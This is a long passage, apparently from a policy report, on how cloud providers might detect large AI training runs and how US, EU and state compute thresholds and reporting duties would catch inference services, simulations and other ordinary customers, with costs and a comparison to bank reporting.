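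The extra examples showed training that looks much like inference, always with the label "training", so the classifier probably learned to classify more inference-like recordings as training. But the hardened version caught all three runs in which Kimpson hid training beside inference, while the unhardened version missed one completely.

False alarms also occurred without hardening. Kimpson made 300 new recordings on his own chip, following Gargiulo and Kulp's design but without any disguised training, and fitted a third classifier to them. With its threshold set on decode and idle recordings, it too flagged 100% of the prefill. A fourth classifier, whose examples included the same prefill recording, flagged 4%. Including a customer's actual workload in the detector's examples seems to matter more than which version of the detector a provider uses.

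These figures all come from a single prefill run of about 15 minutes, with one model on one chip. The rebuilt classifiers were also weaker than the originals, partly because Kimpson's equipment took readings more slowly. They were 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings. The 100% figure is therefore evidence that a good detector can fail completely on one kind of benign workload, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen.

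Rahman and Tajdari appear to have met a related problem. In the last round of their project, they added examples of disguised training and collected more recordings of ordinary language-model inference on data-centre chips, using models of matching size. Their published false-alarm rate is for a classifier that was trained on both.

### Customers whose models the detector has never seen

Cloud providers face the same problem as Kimpson, because their customers keep bringing models that their detectors have never seen. Before a new model arrives, a provider can't tell from its detector whether it will get the 2.4% or the 100%. Both versions had recognized training and decode perfectly, so testing only those would not have revealed the difference.

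A customer with a busy prefill pool would trigger persistent, confident detections under the hardened version, which a provider would normally treat as its strongest evidence.

How serious this is depends on how the provider combines flags from different chips. Suppose a customer serves a model on 12,000 accelerators, the detector flags all of the prefill chips and none of the decode chips, and the provider investigates any account with more than half of its chips flagged. With DeepSeek's ratio of three prefill servers to nine decode servers, the detector would flag 3,000 chips, or 25%, and the provider would not investigate. With the ratio of 3.5 prefill servers to one decode server that Mitra and colleagues found best for slower services, it would flag about 9,300 chips, or 78%, and the provider would investigate. The customer could therefore trigger an investigation just by choosing to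 serve answers a little more slowly.

A rule based on groups of chips would make fewer such mistakes. Prefill servers work in separate groups, of up to 64 chips in Mitra and colleagues' examples, and the groups don't wait for one another. A provider that checked which flagged chips were exchanging data with one another would find hundreds of small groups in the prefill pool and a single very large group in a frontier run. This check would need network records as well as chip readings, and the detectors tested by Kimpson, by Gargiulo and Kulp, and by Rahman and Tajdari did not use traffic between servers.

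## Do synthetic data and hyperparameter sweeps count as part of a training run?

To decide whether synthetic data generation or a hyperparameter sweep belongs to frontier training, an operator needs to know the job's purpose and which computation the relevant law adds to a model's total. Network records can show which chips work together, but not what the customer wants the results for. Generating synthetic data is inference, even if the text is later used to train a frontier model. A hyperparameter sweep is training, but each model in it may be tiny.

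### One batch job, four purposes

In the larger of the two batch jobs worked out earlier, a model with a trillion weights writes ten trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^25 operations and keeps 100,000 H100s busy for 23 days. An AI developer might want the text to train its next frontier model. A bank might use it to train a small model that answers customers' emails. A software company might fill a test database with invented customers, and medical researchers might study invented patient records because they can't get real ones.

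In all four cases the chips process prompts and generate tokens, so power draw, memory use and network traffic look the same. The last three customers would rarely need ten trillion tokens, so size is weak evidence of purpose. A company that generates data for many clients could reach that amount without any of them training a large model.

Heim and colleagues judged that checking details beyond a job's type and total computation, such as which data a model was trained on, would require access to the customer's code and data. The purpose of generated text is even harder to check, because the code may not reveal it. A customer can store the text, decide months later what to do with it, and train on it at another provider, so an honest declaration at the time of the job could later turn out to be wrong.

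### Training that spends most of its time generating

Reinforcement learning, which developers now use to teach language models to reason, combines generation and training in a single job. The model learns from its own attempts at a task. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) divides each round into three stages. In the generation stage, the model writes K answers to each of B prompts, one token at a time. In the assessment stage, other models score the B × K answers. In the training stage, the software runs forward and backward passes over the answers and updates the weights.

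In pre-training, the long first stage, a model learns from a fixed collection of text and doesn't have to generate any. In reinforcement learning, every update changes the model, so its earlier answers are out of date and it has to generate new ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this repeated generation as a bottleneck that pre-training does not have.

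The share of time spent on generation depends largely on the length of the answers. With a small model of 1.5 billion weights, it was at least 50% in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) and averaged 65% across four algorithms in *SRT* (2026). With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation takes up to 70% of computing resources, while *History Rhymes* (2025) measured a time share of 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. The share passed 95% when the limit rose to 32,000 tokens or more.

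In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that adapted two models to Cantonese, the share of reinforcement learning time spent on generation varied widely between stages. In the first, low-compute stage, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. In the main stage, where the answers were much longer, it took 81% and 87%.

For the larger Cantonese model, a typical round in the main stage lasted 889 seconds, and the chips spent 770 of those generating. An operator would see long stretches of decode, with training for at most two minutes in every fifteen. Many chips also wait during generation, because the update can't start until the longest answer is finished. In one round that *History Rhymes* examined, the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation stage.

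A detector that classifies 30-second windows could label at most about 13% of such a job as training. A provider that counted a job as training only if at least half of its windows were flagged would record this one as inference, even if the developer had honestly declared it as training. Under the verification scheme that Heim and colleagues propose, the provider would refer the mismatch for investigation.

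### Time and operations give different shares

These percentages are mostly shares of time, while legal thresholds count operations. The guidelines on general-purpose AI models from the European Commission (2025) include a formula that helps to convert one into the other. For many large language models, training takes about

C ≈ 6 × P × D

operations, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations per weight belong to the forward pass and four to the backward pass. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, or 2 × P operations. If the software generates every token once and trains on it once, then

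generation's share = 2P / (2P + 6P) = 25%

Generation can fill 85% of a job's time and still account for only a quarter of its operations, because decode spends most of its time waiting for memory. If training takes 15% of the time at 35% of the chips' peak speed, and generation performs a third as many operations in the other 85%, then generation runs at about 2% of peak and the whole job averages 7%. An estimate of operations based on billing that assumed 35% throughout would be five times too high.

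Generation's true share depends on the method. It rises if the software generates many answers and trains on only a few, and falls if it trains on each answer several times. *Selective Rollout* (2026), a study of models that act as agents in a simulated household, reports that generation took about 95% of the time but that an update cost roughly 50 times as much per token. The 50 can hardly be a ratio of operations, because the formula puts that ratio at three. If it is a ratio of time, the updates must have covered only about one generated token in a thousand. The 25% is therefore a reasonable first guess, and a provider would need the customer's own records to improve on it.

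Reinforcement learning can also be the largest item on a customer's bill. In the Cantonese project, the main reinforcement learning stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all other kinds of training combined. The project continued training existing models, so neither figure includes the original pre-training. Failed attempts added another 775 GPU-hours.

### Two hundred small runs

The settings that engineers vary in a sweep include the step size η in the update rule, the number of layers in the model and the mixture of data. Suppose a company carries out 200 training runs with different settings, each of 5 × 10^23 operations:

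200 × 5 × 10^23 = 10^26

The compute billed for all 200 runs equals the usual threshold for frontier training, although each model accounts for only 0.5% of it. At 35% utilization, one run takes about 400,000 H100-hours, or 550 chips for a month, and costs about $1.6 million at the Amazon price used earlier. Running all 200 at once would occupy 110,000 chips for a month and cost about $310 million. Few companies could afford a sweep of this size, but a large AI developer could easily reach the same total over a year of smaller sweeps.

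Models of this size are common. The European Commission estimated that training eight existing models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion weights took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations each. The highest estimate was for a language model with one billion weights, which took 370,000 H100-hours to train.

To an operator that looked only at the bill, the sweep could look like one run at the threshold. A detector on each chip would correctly report training every time. A meter on the building would probably pick up a weaker signal, because the power dips of 200 independent groups mostly cancel out, as in a render farm. A 30% drop in each group would become a swing of roughly 2% in the total. Kimpson and colleagues' simulated buildings had only eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, so nobody has tested how their meter would respond to a large sweep.

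Traffic records would help most, since they would show 200 separate groups of 550 chips. That pattern is good evidence that the customer is not training one large model at that moment, but the records wouldn't show what happens to the 200 models afterwards. The customer might delete them all, continue training the best one, or average the weights of several into a single model, and some laws treat these outcomes differently.

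### How much goes to experiments

Sweeps are one part of a much larger body of experimental work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million (10%) went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for basic research, synthetic data and scaling experiments, in which engineers train smaller models to predict how a large one will perform. Epoch AI also does not count "derisking runs", the tests developers carry out to prepare for a final run, as part of that run.

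The estimate covers one company in one year, relies partly on press reports about OpenAI's finances, and measures dollars rather than computing operations. Even if it were off by a factor of two, most of the money would still have gone to experiments and other preparatory work.

At the Amazon price, $5 billion would buy enough H100 time for about sixteen runs of 10^26 operations. OpenAI surely paid different prices and used older chips as well, so the true number may be quite different. But a provider that compared all of OpenAI's 2024 research computing with the threshold would have found it far exceeded, in a year when no released model had crossed it. OpenAI was training frontier models anyway, so the provider would have flagged the right customer for the wrong reason. A laboratory that spent as much on experiments and never trained a large model would have had the same bill.

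Research spending can rise while final training runs get smaller. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall because OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### What four legal texts count

Legislators and regulators differ on what counts as part of a model's training. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act are the most detailed, but they are not binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

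The guidelines define training computation in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the developer counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. To determine whether a model poses "systemic risk", the category for the most capable models, the developer adds up all the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. If the developer generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten.

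The European Commission's cumulative total excludes the computation used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, since that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. It also excludes evaluations, training auxiliary models that score answers, and training a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one (distillation). Developers can leave out computation that helps only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data.

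Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a model's compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The bill's definition doesn't mention synthetic data or failed runs. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has an almost identical rule.

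According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version of New York's law covered models that crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, as well as models distilled from a frontier model. A model trained on a frontier model's answers could therefore have counted as a frontier model in New York even if its own training used far fewer operations. The amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, dropped both the cost test and the distillation test.

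In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. This includes fine-tuning, but the threshold applied to a single training run, and the proposal had no instruction to add runs together. Under the proposal, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as in the formula above.

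| Computation | European Commission, cumulative total | California and New York | Commerce proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counted | Counted | Counted, but each run separately |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Public synthetic data | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
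| Exploratory research | Left out | Not mentioned | Counted only if one run exceeds the threshold |
| Training models that score answers | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The American texts leave room for argument. California's total "shall include" the listed items, which may mean it can include others, and a regulator could argue that generating data for a run is part of the run. A developer could answer that the legislature named fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and could have named synthetic data too, as the EU had done. The developer's reading is closer to the wording, but the definition does not settle the question.

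### The same work under different rules

Suppose a developer uses a finished model for the ten-trillion-token job above, keeps a tenth of the text, and trains a new model on it with a further 9 × 10^25 operations. By the European Commission's cumulative method, the new model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which includes the operations used to generate the discarded text. On the narrower reading of California's law, the total is 9 × 10^25, below the state's threshold of 10^26. If the developer published the data set, the European total would also fall to 9 × 10^25. The operator's records of the job would be the same in every case.

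California's list includes reinforcement learning, which is most naturally read as covering the stage where the model generates answers, since the method can't work without it. On that reading, a developer must count the operations used to generate answers inside a reinforcement-learning loop, but might not have to count them if the same model wrote the same answers a week earlier.

Rules can also differ on which computation inside a loop counts. In the training stage, PPO, a common algorithm, updates the main model and a second model called the critic, which estimates how good the answers are likely to be. GRPO, a newer alternative, updates only the main model. If the critic is as large as the main model and each token passes through once, a PPO round takes about two operations per weight per token to generate the answers, six to update the main model and six to update the critic. The European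 Commission leaves out the critic's training, so the developer would count eight of the fourteen. Under California's wording, all fourteen seem to count. A provider that measured the chips' operations would see only the total and could not divide it among these steps.

If the company deletes all 200 models from the sweep and keeps only what its engineers have learnt, none of the sweep's computation counts toward a later model's total in the EU. If it continues training the best one, that model's 5 × 10^23 operations count. If it averages the weights of all 200 into one model, which engineers sometimes do with models that share a starting point, the whole 10^26 counts. In California, each of the 200 models has its own total, far below the threshold, though a regulator might treat averaging as a material modification. None of the 200 runs would have triggered a report under the Commerce proposal.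 A flag based on the customer's bill would be a false alarm under all four texts, unless the company combined the models.

Adding up stages also changes the result for larger models. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model crosses the 10^26 threshold in California and, once the amended law takes effect in January 2027, in New York. Cooley points out that later modifications can push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not. Under the Commerce proposal, neither stage would have crossed it if the department had treated them as separate runs.

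Failed runs are the clearest case in which the American texts are stricter. A developer might spend 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a run, find that the model has stopped improving, delete it, and succeed with a second run of 8 × 10^25. By the European Commission's principle, the deleted run would not add to the second model's total, because only the engineers learned from it. The first run would still make the developer a frontier developer under the California Legislature's definition, which covers anyone who has trained, or has started to train, a model with that much computing power. The Commerce proposal would have required a report on the first run, and on any planned for the following six months.

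Even for a completed run, the compute a developer declares can differ from what the cloud provider measures. To save memory, training software often discards the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculates them during the backward pass. Doing this for the whole model adds up to two operations per weight and token, so the chips perform up to eight where the formula has six. The European Commission lets developers leave out this repeated work, so a developer could honestly report 10^26 operations while the provider's instruction counters showed 1.33 × 10^26. The Commission expects estimates to be within 30% of the reported figure. This gap is 33%, so a provider that used the same tolerance would question a correct declaration.

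### Specialised models

A model can be large without being general-purpose. Developers train weather models on decades of atmospheric records, protein models on molecular sequences, and driving models on video from cars. A detector that classifies these runs as training is correct.

A carmaker that trained a driving model on 10,000 H100s for three months at 35% utilization would use 2.7 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the usual threshold. The chips would probably form one synchronized group, as in a frontier run, so the traffic records that reveal a sweep would not distinguish the two. The operator would need to know what the model is for, which depends on its training data and outputs.

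The legal texts exempt most of these models by describing what a covered model can do. California's law applies only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A driving model fails at least the last two conditions. The EU usually treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets this test can still fall outside the category if its abilities are narrow. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's example of a model that only transcribes speech, which remains specialised even though its training exceeded 10^23 operations.

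The explanatory section of the Commerce proposal limited reporting to "dual-use foundation models", but the rule itself required a report on any AI model training run above 10^26 operations. As worded, it would have covered an AI weather model trained with that much compute.

The Commerce Department also planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10^23 operations. A protein model trained with 10^24 operations would have exceeded that threshold tenfold, but it would reach only 1% of California's threshold and would probably be too narrow to count as a foundation model there. An operator would have had to know that the data were biological to apply the survey's threshold.

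## Whom do legal thresholds and reporting duties sweep in?

The legal texts compared so far count the operations that went into a model, so only its developer can work out whether it exceeds the threshold. Other rules and proposals base their thresholds on quantities a cloud operator can measure, such as a cluster's capacity or the amount of computing a customer buys. These thresholds matter most to honest customers, because a simulation centre or a chatbot service can exceed them without training anything.

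### Thresholds on a model

Executive Order 14110 made 10^26 operations the usual American threshold. The Commerce Department noted in its proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register in September 2024, that this exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The threshold is still used, although the order is no longer in force. California and New York adopted it, and the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule used it to decide which models' weights needed an export licence. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements in that rule.

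The EU's main threshold is ten times lower. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's guidelines give the lower figure of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models.

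Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. This is convenient for customers with ordinary workloads. A weather service that trains no large model has nothing to declare under these laws, and its cloud provider has no duty to guess what it is doing. Ordinary jobs could come under scrutiny only if a regulator asked the provider for usage records to check a developer's figure, since those records include every other job on the account.

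### Thresholds on a cluster

Executive Order 14110 also required owners of very large clusters to report them. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second for training AI. The September 2024 proposal kept the capacity threshold but raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits a second and no longer mentioned a single data centre.

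The test depends on what the machines could do, so a cluster that only runs simulations counts as much as one that trains models. Reaching 10^20 operations a second on 16-bit numbers takes about 100,000 H100s. If every accelerator in the three largest American research machines were as fast as an H100, which overstates the speed of Frontier's older ones, each machine would reach 3.7 to 6.4 × 10^19 operations a second, below the threshold. On 8-bit numbers, the totals would double and the largest machine would exceed it. The network test is also ambiguous, because all three machines connect each node through several 200-gigabit links, which exceed 300 gigabits only if a regulator adds them together.

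Commercial fleets exceed the threshold more easily. Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power implies a world total of about 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for 120 to 170 clusters of 100,000. If total capacity has since grown as fast as the quarterly additions, the maximum is now about 300 to 440 clusters, or twice that if computing power is measured in 8-bit operations. The real number must be much lower, because many chips are in smaller clusters and the biggest clusters are several times the minimum size. In September 2024, Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters together.

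Those companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter of any qualifying run or cluster, including those planned for the next six months, and answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters. An operator that bought one large cluster for inference would have had to file for about two years.

A report of this kind records that a cluster exists and where it is, not that anyone is training on it, so it isn't a false alarm. An inference company swept in by mistake would lose some staff time. A regulator would be wrong only if it treated the list of clusters as a list of training sites.

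### Thresholds on a customer

A US Commerce Department proposal published in January 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to judge for themselves which transactions to report. They would have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that "results or could result in" the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposal set no threshold for the number of operations and left the technical conditions to later rules.

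On a broad reading, "could result" covers most large rentals, because a customer who rents 50,000 linked accelerators for inference could also train on them. A provider had to report only deals it had "knowledge" of, but under US export rules knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. Commerce's own examples support a narrower reading. In all four, somebody plans to train a large model or the provider has reason to believe they will. But in one example, a job doesn't meet the technical conditions at the start and meets them later, so a provider would have had to keep monitoring after it signed the contract.

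Commerce also asked the public which "red flags" should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training such a model. If a detector's output had become one of those red flags, a false alarm would have created that presumption, and the provider would have needed evidence to rebut it.

The proposed penalties gave providers a reason to report doubtful cases. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and wilful violators faced up to 20 years in prison. Suppose a foreign film studio rents 10,000 chips for a month, for about $28 million at the Amazon price used earlier. If the job turned out to be training, the provider could be fined up to $57 million for not reporting it. Twenty hours of a lawyer's time to prepare a report would cost $3,140 at Commerce's rate of $157 an hour. A provider that expected the maximum penalty would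 do better to report whenever it saw more than about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being penalized for not reporting. The real threshold would be higher, because regulators seldom impose the maximum for an honest oversight and a provider that reports risks losing the customer, but it would still be far below even odds.

The proposal did not apply to customers whose owners were all American, so a Japanese weather service could have been reported under it for a simulation that an American service could run without being reported.

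California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. It would have required operators of clusters above 10^20 operations a second to record the identity and business purpose of any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Because the requirement depended on the amount of computing, a large inference service would have gone through the same check as a frontier developer.

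Newer federal measures depend more on who the customer is. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS says the aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. The rule restricts a Chinese animation studio as much as a Chinese AI laboratory that uses the same amount of computing. How many ordinary customers it affects depends on how much computing counts as significant.

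In January 2026, BIS also set conditions for exporting certain advanced chips to China. The company receiving the chips must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). A bill introduced in Congress in June would let American cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026). Under voluntary reporting, providers would face no penalty for failing to report, which would remove their strongest reason to report doubtful cases.

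| Threshold | What it measures | Who can measure it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, Executive Order 14110 | A training run | Developer | Revoked January 2025 |
| 10^26 operations, California | A model | Developer | In force |
| 10^26 operations, New York | A model | Developer | Takes effect January 2027 |
| 10^25 operations, EU | A general-purpose model | Developer | In force |
| 10^23 operations, EU | A model | Developer | Non-binding guideline |
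| 10^20 operations a second, with a fast network | A cluster | Owner | Order revoked; 2024 proposal not final |
| Deals that "could result in" training | A foreign customer's rental | Cloud provider | 2024 proposal, not enacted |
| "Significant" computing for companies based in China and some other countries | A data centre's service | Operator | In force since November 2026 |

AGORA's catalogue of AI laws and proposals still listed the customer-check proposal as not enacted in a copy dated March 2025, two months after the revocation (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024). The proposal rested on two orders. The revocation removed the order behind the training reports, but not the January 2021 order, from President Trump's first term, that called for identity checks.

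### The case for a high line and the case for a low one

Egan and Heim argued in 2023 for a high threshold. They wrote that monitoring every AI model would collect too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry. They suggested starting at the amount of computation used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time, a level only a handful of models had reached. Training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million, so anyone who crossed the threshold could afford to comply. Under their proposal, providers would track each customer's chip-hours and start the checks before the customer reached the threshold.

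This reasoning is based on the number of models, but the provider would count chip-hours. Egan and Heim set aside computing used for inference. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a service running 1,800 H100s at 35% utilization performs that many in a year. One of Egan and Heim's warning signs for high-risk customers is a request for much more computing power than developers typically use for leading models, and a popular chatbot service fits that description. They recognized that both training and serving large models use intensive computing, and suggested that providers look at how the chips are networked as well as at the hours. The number of customers affected would be small only if the networking check worked.

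The argument for a lower threshold is that smaller runs matter too. Egan and Heim themselves expected better training methods to get the same results from less computation, which might require lowering the threshold over time. They also mentioned existing models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons without massive computation. Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations also supports a lower threshold. A draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 sets some of the lowest thresholds. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those above 10^22, and bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s under supervision. Sixteen H100s reach 10^22 operations in three weeks for about $31,000, so a university laboratory could cross the monitoring threshold with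 one project.

Omaar (2024) responded to the September 2024 proposal in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Omaar objected that thresholds based on computing may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. Both can be true, but lowering the threshold to catch more of the capable models would also bring in more small projects with less money for compliance. The objection about burden is weak at 10^26 operations, because only well-funded developers can afford a run of that size, but it is much stronger at 10^24.

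The table below shows how many H100s a customer needs to cross each threshold at 35% utilization, and which of the ordinary jobs described earlier would cross it. It uses the estimates a provider would make from the bill, which often exceed the computation actually performed.

| Line (operations) | H100s for a month | H100s for a year | Cost at the Amazon price | Ordinary jobs that cross it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
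| 10^26 | 110,000 | 9,000 | $310 million | Large inference fleets, batch generation on 100,000 chips, a 30-year climate simulation |
| 10^25 | 11,000 | 900 | $31 million | Also batch generation on 10,000 chips |
| 10^24 | 1,100 | 90 | $3.1 million | Also rendering one film, the cosmology run on Frontier, a day of benchmarks on Aurora |
| 10^23 | 110 | 9 | $310,000 | Also six hours of nuclear physics on El Capitan |

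As the compute threshold falls, the number of inference services above it grows faster than that of any other workload. The six million or more H100-equivalents outside the five best-resourced frontier developers would be enough for about 660 services that each perform 10^26 operations a year, or 6,600 that each perform 10^25. These are upper limits because some of the chips do other work. At either threshold, inference services could outnumber the models in the forecasts cited earlier by more than twenty to one, so a provider that flagged workloads by scale alone would mostly flag inference services.

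Regulators can also change their thresholds as computing grows. The AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold but gives no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. Egan and Heim also wanted regular reviews that could raise or lower thresholds. Commerce planned to update its thresholds over time and expected this to limit the number of companies affected.

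### What the rules would have cost

Commerce expected its September 2024 proposal to reach few companies, so it estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. If lawyers at $157 an hour did all of it, the total would be $785,000. A national laboratory or an inference company that crossed the cluster line could bear a cost of this size.

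The customer-check proposal would have covered many more companies, and Commerce was far less sure how many. It counted about 25 American cloud providers and added 1,812 telecommunications resellers as an upper limit, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services. It estimated the annual cost at between about $270,000 and $171.7 million, mostly for identifying customers. Handling reports from foreign resellers and on foreign customers, including the reports on AI training, made up about 9% of the total at both ends of the range.

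Commerce assumed that a provider would need 20 minutes on average to report a training deal, which might cover filling in the form but probably not gathering the information. The form asked for the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the chip model, the customer's policies for protecting model weights, and any relevant security incidents in the past four years. A provider could take the chip model from its own records, but it would have to ask the customer for much of the rest. If an honest customer's job only looked like training, the provider would first have to find out that there was no training run to describe.

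Under the proposal, a provider could have avoided the identity checks by setting up an approved programme to deter abuse, but it would still have had to file the training reports.

Commerce's estimate of the government's costs assumed 500 notifications a year, each reviewed by two officials for ten hours each. It put the cost at $409,200, but that figure matches four hours per official; ten hours would cost about $1.02 million. If detectors at all 25 providers produced 61 false flags a year, as in the base-rate example, and the providers reported every one, Commerce would have received about 1,500 mistaken reports, three times the total it had planned for. This probably overstates the problem, because few providers host as many large jobs as the one in the example and the proposal excluded American customers.

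Spending 20 hours on each of 1,500 reports would take about 15 full-time officials and cost roughly $3 million a year, which a government could afford. It is less clear whether officials would keep reading carefully if almost every report were about a simulation or a chatbot.

### What happened when banks had to report

Banks have had similar duties for half a century. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, they file two main kinds of report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A currency transaction report is required when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, much as exceeding a capacity threshold would trigger a cluster report. A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement, like a cloud provider's report that a customer seems to be training a large model.

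Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry. Filing too many reports carried little risk for banks compared with filing too few, and Commerce's proposed penalties would have put cloud providers in the same position.

FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million currency transaction reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The 2024 federal budget funded about 350 staff at the bureau, according to Egan and Heim, or one for every 13,000 suspicious activity reports. Most people who use the reports work in police forces and other federal agencies that search FinCEN's database, so the ratio exaggerates the backlog. Even so, FinCEN's staff could not examine each report closely on arrival.

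Fewer figures exist on how many reports were useful. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of its members about their alerts and reports in 2017. Their software and staff raised about 16 million alerts, from which the banks filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or 4%. Among the banks that kept track, a median of about 4% of those reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The institute lobbies for lighter reporting rules, and a report that prompts no inquiry may still help an investigator who finds it years later. But even if the true share were five times higher, most reports would have led to no inquiry.

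The $10,000 line has not changed since the early 1970s, when that sum was worth roughly $75,000 in today's money. Because the threshold is not adjusted for inflation, the rule has come to cover more and more ordinary cash businesses, though regulators never decided to include them.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in the United States in 2022. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, and it covers much more than filing reports. The Commerce Department's highest cost estimate for its cloud proposal is about 0.4% of that amount.

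Cloud reporting would differ from bank reporting in several ways. Banks handle payments for hundreds of millions of people, while only a few hundred or a few thousand customers worldwide rent enough chips to matter, so cloud reports would never reach millions a year. A provider can call each of these customers. A bank must not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but the customer-check proposal listed contacting the customer as one possible response to signs of malicious cyber activity.

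Banks also know more about what they report. A bank sees the sum, the date and usually the other party, and it knows exactly when a cash deposit passes $10,000. A cloud provider that estimates operations from a bill can be wrong by a factor of 27, as in the cosmology run on Frontier, and it cannot look at the customer's code to find out why. A provider is therefore likely to misjudge a large job more often than a bank misjudges a cash deposit, even though it would file very few reports.

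A currency report on a restaurant's weekend takings contains little that a rival could use, whereas a training report under the customer-check proposal would have included the size, timing and hardware of a company's project, along with its security practices.

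## What does a mistaken flag do to customers' trust?

A mistaken flag can reveal a customer's business to officials, and the customer may lose access to its machines during the review. Suppose a European drug company rents 4,000 H100s from an American provider for six weeks to simulate how candidate drugs bind to a protein. Its software calculates the forces on the atoms with a neural network, as DeePMD does, so the job can look like training. An estimate from billing records, assuming the chips run at full speed, comes to 1.5 × 10^25 operations. In the second week, the provider's detector flags the job as training.

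The provider would probably start by asking the drug company what the job is. The company could name its software without giving much away, but a sceptical provider might ask for the input files, which show the protein and the molecules the company is testing. Drug companies keep both secret because a rival could start work on the same protein. If the provider then reported the job to a government, officials would have the same information, and the company could not control who read it.

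No provider is publicly known to have mistaken a customer's job for frontier training and then questioned, reported or suspended the customer, so the harm to trust is so far hypothetical. The US proposal that would have required such reports never took effect. But providers have suspended honest customers after other kinds of automated flags, so there is better evidence about stopped jobs.

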